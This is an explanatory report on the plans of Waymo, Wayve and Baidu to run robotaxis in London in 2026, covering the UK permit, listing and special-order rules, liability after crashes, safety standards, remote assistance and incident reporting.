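# Robotaxi trials by Waymo, Wayve and Baidu in London in 2026

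## What was planned for London in 2026, and what has happened?

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers book for paid trips, with or without a person in the driving seat who can take over. By 2026 companies were selling rides with nobody in that seat in several American and Chinese cities, but not in Britain. Three companies planned to bring robotaxis to London that year: the British start-up Wayve, the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By December only Wayve was carrying paying passengers, in partnership with Uber and with a licensed driver in every car. Waymo was testing, and Baidu was aiming for 2027.

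### The basic terms

A safety driver is the person who can take over from the car. Under the UK government's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, the safety driver should watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, so that they can take back control even if the car gives no warning. A service is supervised if it keeps a safety driver on board, and driverless if the driving seat is empty.

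The Department for Transport's guidance for companies, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The task includes steering and braking as well as tactical choices, such as when to change lane. Cruise control and lane keeping do only part of it and leave the rest to a human. Each ADS is designed to work only in certain places and conditions, called its operational design domain. These might be particular streets, up to a particular speed, in rain but not in snow.

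A driverless car may still receive remote assistance, which is advice from someone in an operations centre, for instance about a way round a blocked road. The Department for Transport accepts remote assistance in driverless services only if the adviser does not steer. A car does not qualify if it needs a person to control it or monitor it for safety while the software drives.

Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority, licenses two kinds of hired car, black cabs and private hire vehicles. Only black cabs, which are licensed as taxis, may pick up people who hail them in the street. Their drivers must first pass the Knowledge, a test that requires memorising hundreds of routes and takes years of study. Private hire vehicles, such as Uber cars, may carry only passengers who have booked them. A request made through an app counts as a booking, even though technology companies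 call these apps "ride-hailing" services. All three robotaxi companies plan to take passengers through apps and do not plan to pick up people who hail them in the street.

### Trials, pilots and what "taking part" means

British officials distinguish between a trial and a pilot, though newspapers use the words for much the same thing. A trial has a safety driver and a pilot does not. Companies have run trials on British roads since January 2015. A pilot needs an exemption from some vehicle rules, official recognition that the car can drive itself and, if it carries passengers, a permit for that.

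The government's pilot scheme is a set of rules under which a company, alone or with partners, may apply to run a driverless service. Each application describes its own cars, service, area and dates, and the Department for Transport judges each one on its merits, with no guarantee of acceptance. Permission for one company would not extend to the others. A company can also test with a safety driver without entering the scheme. In early 2026, *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, described government robotaxi trials due to start in the spring and a pilot programme that Wayve, Waymo and Baidu planned to join. Readers could have mistaken this for a joint trial with a common start date and a shared area of London.

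### The companies and their partners

Robotaxi ventures often split the work, with one company supplying the driving system and another bringing the customers and managing the cars. These arrangements differ by city, so companies that compete in one may collaborate in another, as Agence France-Presse observed in The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026). Waymo and Uber, for example, are partners in Austin and Atlanta but rivals in London.

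Wayve and Uber, its partner in London, announced their plan in June 2025. They always intended to start with a human in the driving seat and remove that person later. Wayve installs its system in Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars but does not want to become a carmaker. Chan describes its business as hardware and software that could make any vehicle autonomous, and Nissan has agreed to build cars with the technology for sale in Japan and North America by 2027.

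Waymo takes bookings through its own app. Its London cars are electric Jaguar I-Paces, and a fleet services company called Moove maintains them. By May 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in eleven American metropolitan areas.

Baidu runs its robotaxis under the name Apollo Go and has two British partnerships. International Fleet World's *Uber and Lyft partner with China's Baidu for UK robotaxi trials* (2025) reported both in December 2025. One is with Uber, which has agreements with two of the three companies. The other is with Lyft, Uber's American competitor, and Freenow, the taxi-booking app Lyft owns. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, expected to start with dozens of cars and later have hundreds. Baidu's London testing since then has been with Lyft and Freenow. Lyft is to handle bookings and daily operations, while Baidu provides its RT6 cars and technical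 support.

### The plan as it stood in February 2026

On 10 June 2025, transport secretary Heidi Alexander announced in the UK government's *Driving innovation* (2025) that small driverless pilots would start in spring 2026, a year earlier than planned. A wider rollout would have to wait for the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which governs self-driving vehicles, to take effect from the second half of 2027. The government hoped for 38,000 jobs and an industry worth £42 billion by 2035. In July, it began consulting on the permit rules because existing taxi, private hire and bus law is hard to apply to a service with no driver, as Alexander told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2025).

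The companies then set their own dates to fit this timetable. Waymo (2025) announced in October that it would come to London the next year, and included a welcome from Alexander that referred to "our proposed piloting scheme". The scheme was still a proposal because the permit rules did not yet exist. At that point, according to Fortune (2025), not even the British developers Wayve and Oxa had been able to run fully autonomous tests. newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025) described Waymo's first step as a small fleet with safety drivers, in an area of 259 square kilometres. Uber expected its first British pilot in the first half of 2026.

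Waymo gave more specific plans on 28 January 2026, at an event in the London Transport Museum. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reported a pilot service in April and a full public service from as soon as September. It added that these dates depended on the government, which planned to change the regulations in the second half of 2026. In February, the publicly known plan was this timetable and the trials that Chan expected in the spring.

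The date for the regulations is puzzling. The IET's *Waymo's driverless robotaxis will hit London streets later this year* (2026) described the change as an update to regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act that would let driverless services operate legally. Burnett's *Mind the cab* (2026) also connected it with secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an existing Act. Both descriptions fit the permit regulations, but those came sooner. Transport minister Lightwood laid them before Parliament on 23 April (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation* gave 15 May as the date they would take effect.

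Since June 2025, the government's date for driverless pilots had been spring 2026. Its date for the full Act was the second half of 2027. The January reports, which gave the second half of 2026 for the pilot rules, may have combined the two dates, though that is a guess. Their date also conflicted with Waymo's schedule, because a driverless passenger pilot in April would have started before the rules that allowed it. The government did lay regulations under the Act in July 2026, but they cover the marketing of automated vehicles and start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

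### What happened to the dates

| Date | What happened | What the plan had been |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | The government moved driverless pilots to spring 2026 | Pilots a year later |
| October 2025 | Waymo announced that it would come to London | Driverless rides during 2026 |
| December 2025 | Uber and Lyft each announced a partnership with Baidu | Uber: a first pilot in the first half of 2026. Lyft: tests during 2026 |
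| April 2026 | Waymo began autonomous tests, with safety drivers | A Waymo pilot with passengers |
| 15 May 2026 | The permit regulations took effect | Spring 2026 in the government's timetable; the second half of 2026 in press reports |
| 28 July 2026 | Baidu and Lyft began tests in the borough of Brent, with safety drivers | Tests, then a launch, during 2026 |
| August 2026 | TfL granted private hire licences for 15 Wayve cars | Supervised rides in the summer |
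| 3 September 2026 | Uber and Wayve opened a supervised service | Supervised rides in the summer; from Waymo, a paid driverless service from September |
| Early December 2026 | Uber and Wayve carried passengers with safety drivers; Waymo was testing; Baidu was aiming for 2027 | Driverless services open to the public |

The government kept roughly to its date, but the driverless services did not follow. In January, safety drivers were still operating Waymo's cars to map the streets. By mid-April, the company had announced its first autonomous tests in the city, as Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* reported. Although the headline uses the word "pilots", these tests were officially a trial, and they replaced the passenger pilot that Waymo had intended for that month.

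On 22 May, a week after the regulations took effect, the UK government announced in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) that permit applications were open. The companies' comments in the announcement were already cautious. Sarah Gates of Wayve looked forward to a "supervised passenger service" that year, although the new permits were for services without supervision. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo hoped that the company would "soon" become part of London's transport network, and did not repeat the September date.

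Baidu's target for launching in London slipped from 2026 to 2027 over a few weeks in the summer. In June, Jeremy Bird, Lyft's head of global growth, told Agence France-Presse that tests would start in the coming weeks and a London launch would follow later in the year. Tests started on 28 July, according to *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* (Dent, 2026). By then, the partners hoped to open the service to the public from 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*. They showed an RT6 in London on 22 October, but two days later EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reported that they still had no confirmed launch date.

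Only Wayve and Uber carried passengers in 2026, and they used a different legal route. *Uber und Partnerfirma bekommen Robotaxi-Lizenz in London*, a German agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reported their licence on 6 August. The service opened four weeks later with a small number of cars. The next day, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) pointed out that these are licensed private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the new permit route. It was unclear how long approval to remove the driver would take. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said "that process is still playing out" in BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

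In September, the month Waymo had targeted, London was far behind the company's US business. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* that Waymo had opened driverless services in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas within a fortnight. On 15 September, no operator had permission to sell driverless rides to the public in London. No permit is known to have been granted since, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's online form, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, was still open to applicants in late November.

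## How can a car legally carry passengers in Britain with no driver?

A driverless taxi service in Britain needs three permissions, all from the national government: an exemption, official recognition and a passenger permit. A car with a safety driver needs none of them, so companies could test in London before the permit rules existed.

### What companies could already do

British law lets software steer a car on a public road as long as a person remains responsible for the driving. The government's Code of Practice explains how to run such trials within existing law, and *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), guidance for local authorities, lists its main conditions. Someone must be ready, able and willing to take back control, and the vehicle must be roadworthy and insured. A company that meets these conditions can test any level of automation on any road. It needs no permit or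 approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*.

The Code is not legally binding. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the government's self-driving unit to the London Assembly, points out that a company's compliance may still count in legal proceedings after a crash. Under the Code, companies should also train their safety drivers and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the test is acceptably safe.

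A trial does not become a pilot just because the driving seat is empty. The March 2026 guidance for local authorities described the responsible person as a driver or operator "in or out of the vehicle", so a remote operator who was ready to take over could apparently have met the condition. The government revised the Code on 24 June to simplify and clarify what safety drivers should do, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The three permissions are for cars that nobody, on board or elsewhere, has to control or monitor.

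Until 2026, a company that wanted to carry passengers during a trial also needed the ordinary licences for a taxi, private hire or bus service. Uber and Wayve chose private hire licensing. The new permit is an alternative, because Parliament defined an "automated passenger service" to include vehicles on trial as well as vehicles that already drive themselves. A service with safety drivers could therefore apply for a permit. Those drivers would still need a taxi or private hire driver's licence, because the government is making this a condition of permits during the pilot period.

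### The exemption: a vehicle special order

Regulation 107 of the 1986 regulations on the construction and use of vehicles prohibits leaving a motor vehicle unattended on the road unless its engine is off and its brake is set. A car that drives around empty would break this rule. Section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 allows the transport secretary to exempt a vehicle from such rules by issuing a vehicle special order.

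The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) handles these orders for the transport secretary. Applicants must name each rule that the car cannot meet, explain why, and describe what they will do instead to keep it safe. The Department for Transport expects these rules to include regulation 107. An order applies to individual cars, identified by registration or chassis number. The company must meet conditions such as reporting collisions and traffic offences, and notifying the VCA before certain software changes. The government can revoke the order if the company breaks these conditions.

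Even with the exemption, cars need ordinary approval and registration before they can use the road. Approval rules do not yet allow for cars without a driver's seat or manual controls, and the department considers such designs unlikely to pass. London's first driverless taxis will therefore probably still have a steering wheel.

### Recognition: the list of self-driving vehicles

Under section 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the transport secretary must keep a list of vehicles that can drive themselves. A listed vehicle must, in the transport secretary's opinion, be capable of driving itself safely in at least some circumstances, and it must be lawful to use it that way on British roads. A vehicle is "driving itself" when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

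A vehicle must be lawful to use before it can join the list, so a driverless taxi that breaks the rule on unattended vehicles first needs an exemption through the special order. In practice, the government considers the exemption and the listing together, on the same evidence. In early May 2026, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), the official page for the list, contained no vehicles.

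Once a car is on the list, the company can register it as self-driving, and the insurer takes on a special liability for crashes. The car also becomes eligible for a driverless passenger permit, because during the pilot period the department accepts only listed vehicles as "designed or adapted to travel autonomously". A company that fails to get the exemption will therefore not get the other two permissions either.

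### The passenger permit

Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the automated passenger services (APS) permit. Each permit must specify the areas and vehicles it covers, how long it lasts and any conditions. For taxi-like services in England, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides applications on behalf of the transport secretary.

The permit's main effect comes from section 83. While the holder is providing a permitted service, its car does not count as a taxi, a private hire vehicle or a bus under the licensing laws, which go back to 1847. This removes the need for a licensed driver, an operator's licence and a vehicle licence. Speed limits, parking rules and all other traffic laws still apply. The licensing laws would apply again if a company carried passengers outside the permitted area or in a car that the permit did not cover.

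Connick drew on a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, to illustrate why the older licensing laws fit driverless services badly. A car club rents out a car and a private hire firm supplies a car with a driver, but that distinction disappears if the car can drive itself to the customer's destination.

A company does not yet have to use the new permit. It can still use the ordinary licensing routes, although these may be "difficult and cumbersome" for a driverless service, according to the guidance for local authorities. The government expects to make the permit compulsory for driverless passenger services when the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect.

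### What the 2026 regulations add

Part 5 left much of the procedure to secondary legislation, which came in the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/439). The regulations cover what happens to a permit after it is granted and leave to guidance how applications are made and decided. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) explains the choices behind the regulations.

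A permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence, but the first permits will last about 12 to 18 months. This shorter period is set by government policy rather than the regulations, so ministers could lengthen it without new legislation. In *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026), Jones Day expects permits of up to five years once the whole Act is in force.

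Holders can apply for renewal between six and two months before a permit expires. A company with a 12-month permit would therefore apply between the sixth and tenth months, when it may have little more than half a year of driverless service to show. If the decision is late, the old permit continues until the DVSA decides or the permit reaches the five-year limit. Some respondents to the government's consultation feared that companies would deliberately delay the process. The government replied that it could act against a holder who did so in bad faith.

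The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit without the holder's agreement. The grounds include breaking a condition, serious or repeated traffic offences, serious disruption to traffic, and unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. A false statement in the application is also enough, even if the applicant believed it. The holder normally receives notice and can respond first, but in urgent cases the government can suspend the permit immediately and hear the holder afterwards.

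A technology developer told the consultation that an immediate suspension could threaten a company's survival, and asked for a definition of "urgent" and a right of appeal to a court. One local authority worried instead that councils and the police would not be able to stop a dangerous service themselves. The government kept its proposal. Suspension and withdrawal are its main sanctions for now, because the provisions on civil penalties are not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10) and section 93* lists those provisions among the parts of the Act that ministers left out when they brought Part 5 into force.

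A company that disagrees with a DVSA decision has 28 days to ask the DVSA to review it. Several respondents objected to the DVSA reviewing its own decisions. The Law Commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal, and taxi and private hire firms can take licensing disputes to a magistrates' court. The government considers an internal review proportionate for the first services. The critics have a good case, because a company could lose its whole business through a decision that no independent body would reconsider on its merits, although a court could still rule on whether the decision was lawful.

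The regulations also restrict the disclosure of information that companies must hand over under their permits. Passing it on without authority is a criminal offence, but the regulations authorise disclosure for certain purposes, such as publishing facts about safety incidents in the public interest or giving evidence to a court.

### What the consultation changed

The government received 169 responses to its consultation, which ran from 21 July to 28 September 2025. Individuals sent 84 and local authorities sent 25. Three groups sent nine each: the self-driving industry, insurers, and operators of taxis, private hire vehicles and buses. The other 33 came from emergency services, charities, lawyers, trade unions and others. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

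Of the 137 people who answered, 86 (63%) were in favour of shorter first permits. The summary at the front of the government's response gives "approximately 66%". Leaving out those who did not know does not explain the difference, because that would produce 69%. The 63% figure is safer to use because the response gives the numbers behind it.

Charging no application fee at first had less support. Of 127 people who answered, 46% opposed this and 40% agreed. Among local authorities, 12 of 17 were opposed, most often because they worried about paying for their own part in the decisions. The government went ahead anyway. It said it could not set an accurate fee until it knew what the scheme cost to run, and that it would introduce fees later.

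The consultation led to only one change in the regulations. Lightwood told Parliament that this change would allow wider sharing of information with emergency responders. Firefighters, for example, may need to know how to isolate a car's power supply or where to cut the car open, and one fire service may want to pass this information on to another.

The regulations did not need a vote in Parliament. A minister signed them into law and then laid them before Parliament, where either House could vote to annul them. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records this procedure as "made negative". The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considered the regulations on 19 May, four days after they took effect. Its *2nd Report* (2026), published on 22 May, drew them to the special attention of the House, which alerts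 members to a measure but does not stop it.

### An example: ten cars in one borough

Suppose a company wants to run ten driverless electric cars in the London borough of Camden, with all bookings through an app. It might go through these steps:

1. **First contact.** The company describes its cars, driving system and business plan to the VCA, the DVSA and the government's self-driving unit. It also talks to TfL, Camden council and the emergency services. These talks have no time limit, and the company can still change its plans in response.

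2. **The application for the cars.** The company asks the VCA for a special order and a place on the list. The VCA may ask for a demonstration before it accepts the application. It then assesses the driving system, cyber security and the way the company will run the cars, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* outlines.

3. **The application for the service.** The company sends the DVSA its plans for running the service and keeping passengers safe, along with evidence of its finances. The DVSA can work on this while the VCA examines the cars. It reads the documents, visits the company's operations and inspects the cars.

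4. **Local views.** The DVSA consults Camden, as a traffic authority, and the emergency services if it thinks the service would substantially affect them. It also asks for the consent of TfL, which has six weeks to answer.

5. **The decision.** If everything is satisfactory, the VCA issues the special order, the transport secretary adds the cars to the list and the DVSA grants the permit. Part 5 sets no deadline for the DVSA's decision, so the company cannot work out a launch date from the six weeks alone.

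6. **After the launch.** The DVSA monitors the service. If the company wants to add another ten cars, it must ask for a change to its permit, and TfL must consent again.

The company must also choose its area carefully, because under the 2024 Act a service operates wherever it carries passengers. A trip from Camden to Heathrow Airport, in west London, would need a permit that covered the whole journey. TfL would be the only licensing authority involved, since the whole route is in London. A trip to Watford, just outside London, would also need the consent of the licensing authority there.

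### Who is liable after a crash?

If one of the Camden cars hit a cyclist during a trial, the safety driver would be responsible in the same way as any other driver, even if the software had been steering. As with any other crash, the cyclist would normally have to show that someone had been negligent to get compensation.

Once the car is on the list and driving itself, section 2 of the 2018 Act makes its insurer directly liable for injuries it causes. An injured cyclist, pedestrian or passenger must show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but does not have to prove that a person was careless or that the software was faulty.

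The insurer can still pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. If the claim was worth £100,000 and a court found the cyclist 20% responsible, the insurer would owe £80,000. It could then try to recover that money from anyone else legally liable to the cyclist, such as a developer whose faulty software caused the crash. The cyclist can therefore be compensated before the companies settle the technical dispute.

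The insurer is not liable for damage to the self-driving car itself or to goods it is carrying for payment, and its liability for other property damage is capped. It can refuse to cover an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but it cannot reject an injured cyclist's claim for that reason.

Section 2 applies only if the car was driving itself at the time, so it would not apply if someone in an operations centre had been controlling the car. The car's data could settle the question, and insurers told the consultation that permit holders should have to share it with them. The government declined to require this and left it to the terms of each insurance policy. An insurer that did not negotiate good access could have difficulty recovering its money from a developer.

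Liability for compensation is separate from punishment for traffic offences. During the pilot period, the police and councils will deal with offences as usual, which may mean sending a penalty notice to the car's registered keeper. The permit holder must report to the police any accident that a driver would otherwise have to report. Passengers are not responsible for how the car drives.

### What the rest of the Act will change

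The government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. Authorisation will then replace the list as the way to approve self-driving vehicles, and the law will divide responsibility for them among separate roles.

Every authorised vehicle will need an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. This will usually be the carmaker or software developer, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

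Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who has certain responsibilities but does not drive while the system is on. A robotaxi with an empty driving seat will instead need a no-user-in-charge operator. This licensed company must maintain the car and detect and deal with problems during journeys, such as breakdowns.

| Responsibility | Pilot period | After full implementation |
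|---|---|---|
| Keeping the driving system up to standard | Permit holder and its partners | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Maintenance and problems on the road | Permit holder and its partners | No-user-in-charge operator |
| Service to passengers | Permit holder | Permit holder |
| Penalties for breaking permit conditions | Changes to the permit, suspension or withdrawal | The same, plus fines |

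One company could take on all three roles, which might suit Waymo, since it develops its own driving system and takes its own bookings. Baidu and Lyft could divide them, with Baidu responsible for the driving system and Lyft for daily operations and passengers. The government has not yet made all the detailed rules for the new regulatory system. A permit of 12 to 18 months granted in early 2027 would still be in force when the new roles are due to begin, so the first driverless services may have to switch from the permit to the new system after they have started carrying passengers.

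## What must a company prove before the safety driver can go?

To run a driverless service, a company must show that its automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport set this standard in its 31 March 2026 guidance for applicants, which has four tables of requirements covering the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator.

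### The competent and careful driver

A driving system can be dangerous because a component such as a camera fails, or because the design is not good enough even when every component works. For example, it might fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair. The department expects companies to deal with both kinds of risk. Its guidance suggests the engineering standard ISO 26262 for malfunctions and "ISO 21488", probably a misprint for ISO 21448, for shortcomings in the intended design.

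The comparison with a human driver comes from existing law. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" (officials use the words in either order) as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. A court applies it to one driver on one occasion, but the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) must apply it to software that will make thousands of journeys. The pilot guidance does not specify how to measure the software's safety or which human drivers to compare it with.

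It matters which drivers the system is compared with. Suppose all drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones, average ten injury crashes per ten million miles, while careful and competent drivers average six. A driving system with eight would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the standard.

The government has started to define "competent and careful" in a draft statement of safety principles. According to the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Law Commissions had considered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents could not agree on one. The previous government then proposed the first, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

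Some people still consider this standard too low, given what the technology can do. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that could make roads safer. Members of the public who discussed the standard in six workshops gave it moderate support but often found its wording ambiguous.

The draft describes careful and competent driving as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. Its ten principles also cover matters specific to self-driving vehicles, such as staying within the limits of the system's design. Ministers will use the final statement to authorise vehicles under the full 2024 Act. BIBA, the insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027, so the first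 pilots could start before it is final.

For the pilots, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the VCA have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human candidates. They intend to use the resulting "behavioural competencies" first to assess applications for special orders. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which it would compare with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

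### Why there is no numerical target

One respondent to the department's call for evidence and one participant in its public workshops suggested setting a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against such a target, mainly because the first fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met it.

Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a pilot fleet drives a million miles in a year. If the cars were exactly as safe as the human drivers, and crashes happened independently, the fleet would have a 37% chance of finishing the year without an injury crash. Over about three million miles, the chance of having none would fall to 5%. The department also mentions differences between types of road and the unreliable collision records of some police forces. Collision figures for a new service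 become available only after officials have let it on the road.

Judging behaviour requires fewer miles, but it can miss rare errors. An examiner can see whether a car gives a cyclist enough room, but a few test drives will probably not reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 encounters with cyclists. The department reasons that if individual vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but unproven, because software can fail in situations people find easy.

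Averages can also hide differences between road users or conditions. For instance, a fleet could reduce total injuries while injuring more cyclists. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) warned the government about this problem with averages, noting that human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. One draft principle would rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Under another, companies that compare their systems with human drivers should use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

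### How a safety case works

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts a safety case, which is a company's documented argument that its vehicles are safe, with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must pass.

A company might claim in its safety case that the car stops for people on zebra crossings at night. It would then have to show that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing, that the software recognises that the person is about to cross, and that the car can brake in time on a wet road. Its evidence might come from simulations, track tests and drives with a safety driver. The company must also explain why this evidence supports the claim. Ten thousand successful simulations would prove little if dark clothing were easier to see in the simulator than on a London street. The department therefore requires companies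 to show that their virtual testing is suitable for its purpose.

The safety case supplies the evidence for the most important vehicle requirements. The company must show that the system can do the whole driving task safely and lawfully without a person controlling or monitoring it, and that people can interact with it safely. The car must also record data about its safety performance and resist electromagnetic interference.

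After any initial demonstration, the VCA's full assessment includes auditing how the company develops and tests its system and reviewing the safety case. Spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads check the company's evidence. The department does not give a minimum number of these tests or say how much of London they should cover.

### What the operator must show

A safety management system is a company's way of finding and controlling risks. It might determine who can halt the service or who must approve a software update. It is supposed to keep the service safe as the software and streets change, whereas the safety case is an argument about the driving system. The company must document the management system and keep it in place throughout the pilot. Auditors check the documents and the evidence that staff follow them.

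The operator, the organisation that runs the cars each day, must meet separate requirements. These also apply to any contractors that do part of this work.

| What the operator must do | Evidence on paper | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with faults during journeys | Procedures, including plans for system failures | Assessors watch staff carry out the procedures on site |
| Deal with problems involving passengers or goods | Details of monitoring systems in and on the car | Demonstration of the monitoring |
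| Provide safe remote assistance | Response plans and evidence about communications | Practical assessment |
| Maintain the cars and manage software | Procedures for maintenance and checks before use | Evidence that staff follow the procedures |
| Insure the service | Policy covering the pilot and the liabilities involved | No separate check listed |
| Protect systems and data | Cyber security self-assessment and data-handling procedures | No separate check listed |
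| Manage incidents | Incident plan and training documents | General on-site assessment before launch |

If a listed assessment is impractical or unsuitable, the company can propose another, but must explain why it is equivalent. This flexibility makes sense for systems as different as Wayve's and Waymo's, but it also makes the results harder to compare.

### Why remote staff may only advise

Remote staff may suggest a way round a lorry blocking the street, but the car must do the driving. This is partly because a car that relied on a remote driver would not legally count as driving itself, so it could not join the list.

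Delay is also a practical problem for remote driving. At 20 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres in half a second. If the camera image took that long to reach a remote driver and the command to return, the car would travel that far on top of the distance it covered while the driver reacted. Advice about a blocked road is less urgent, and the car can wait for it while its own software continues to watch for pedestrians.

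The Department for Transport wants evidence about the connection's latency (the delay), bandwidth (how much data it can carry) and coverage (where it works). Companies must also describe what happens when the connection fails, and test the whole arrangement. The guidance gives no maximum delay or minimum coverage. A car that can wait safely for a long time can manage with a less reliable connection than one that stops in the middle of a junction.

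Advice can be hard to distinguish from control. Suppose a remote worker draws a path round the lorry. The worker is advising if the software checks the path for obstacles and can refuse it, but is in effect steering if the car simply follows it. The department recognises that some remote roles carry more risk than others, and may set extra requirements for staff who can strongly influence how a car drives.

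### Cyber security

An attacker who broke into an operations centre might be able to interfere with many cars at once, so the security requirements cover both the vehicles and the operator. Assessors check the vehicles against two existing UN regulations, No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates. The operator must assess itself against the Cyber Assessment Framework, published by the government's National Cyber Security Centre, and supply evidence. It may also have to provide a diagram of how data moves between the cars and remote staff.

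Staff with legitimate access could also do damage. Companies should assess the risk of each role, consider criminal record checks and control who can enter sensitive areas. They also need plans for a power cut or fire at the operations centre. The department expects more detailed evidence from companies with more vehicles or more remote control over them.

### What must the company report?

The special order requires the company to continue reporting after the service starts. The deadlines run from when it learns of an event.

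| Event | First notice | Fuller report | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety occurrence involving the driving system, such as a collision | Within 24 hours | Within 30 days | Frequency set for each pilot |
| Cyber incident involving a vehicle | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days | Frequency set for each pilot |
| Cyber incident involving the operator | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days | None listed |

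Companies must report suspected cyber attacks as well as confirmed ones, and can send incomplete information at first. The VCA decides for each pilot which hardware and software changes the company must report before making them.

The passenger permit's own reporting rules require the holder to notify the DVSA of critical incidents within 24 hours. These include injuries that need medical attention, vehicle fires, alleged safety defects and dangerous events that could reasonably have led to a collision. The holder must report less serious matters, such as parking offences, "without unreasonable delay".

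The permit rules put a car's failure to reach a "minimum risk condition", such as a safe stop, in the less serious group. A car stranded in a junction could fall into either group, depending on whether it might reasonably have caused a collision. The company would make that judgement first, and it might prefer the less serious label.

### The UN regulation

Much of the assessment follows a UN regulation on automated driving systems that was still a draft when the department published its guidance. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries including the United States and China approved the same rules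 under a separate agreement.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation No. 185.

The VCA does not have to wait, because the pilot guidance uses the regulation to inform the assessment but does not require approval under it. However, the guidance refers to the March draft, which has since changed. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists amendments to the requirements for fallback and data recording. An applicant would need to agree with the VCA on which version to use.

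Even the final regulation will not fully define "competent and careful". Its drafters chose to rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They could use a model of a human driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and regulators would not assume that any one method was better.

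### Can the regulator check the evidence?

The assessment's main weakness is that the company produces most of the evidence. It usually builds or chooses the simulator, selects many of the test situations and keeps the driving records. It also argues that its system meets the standard. An assessor can find a mistake in that argument more easily than a dangerous situation the company never thought to test.

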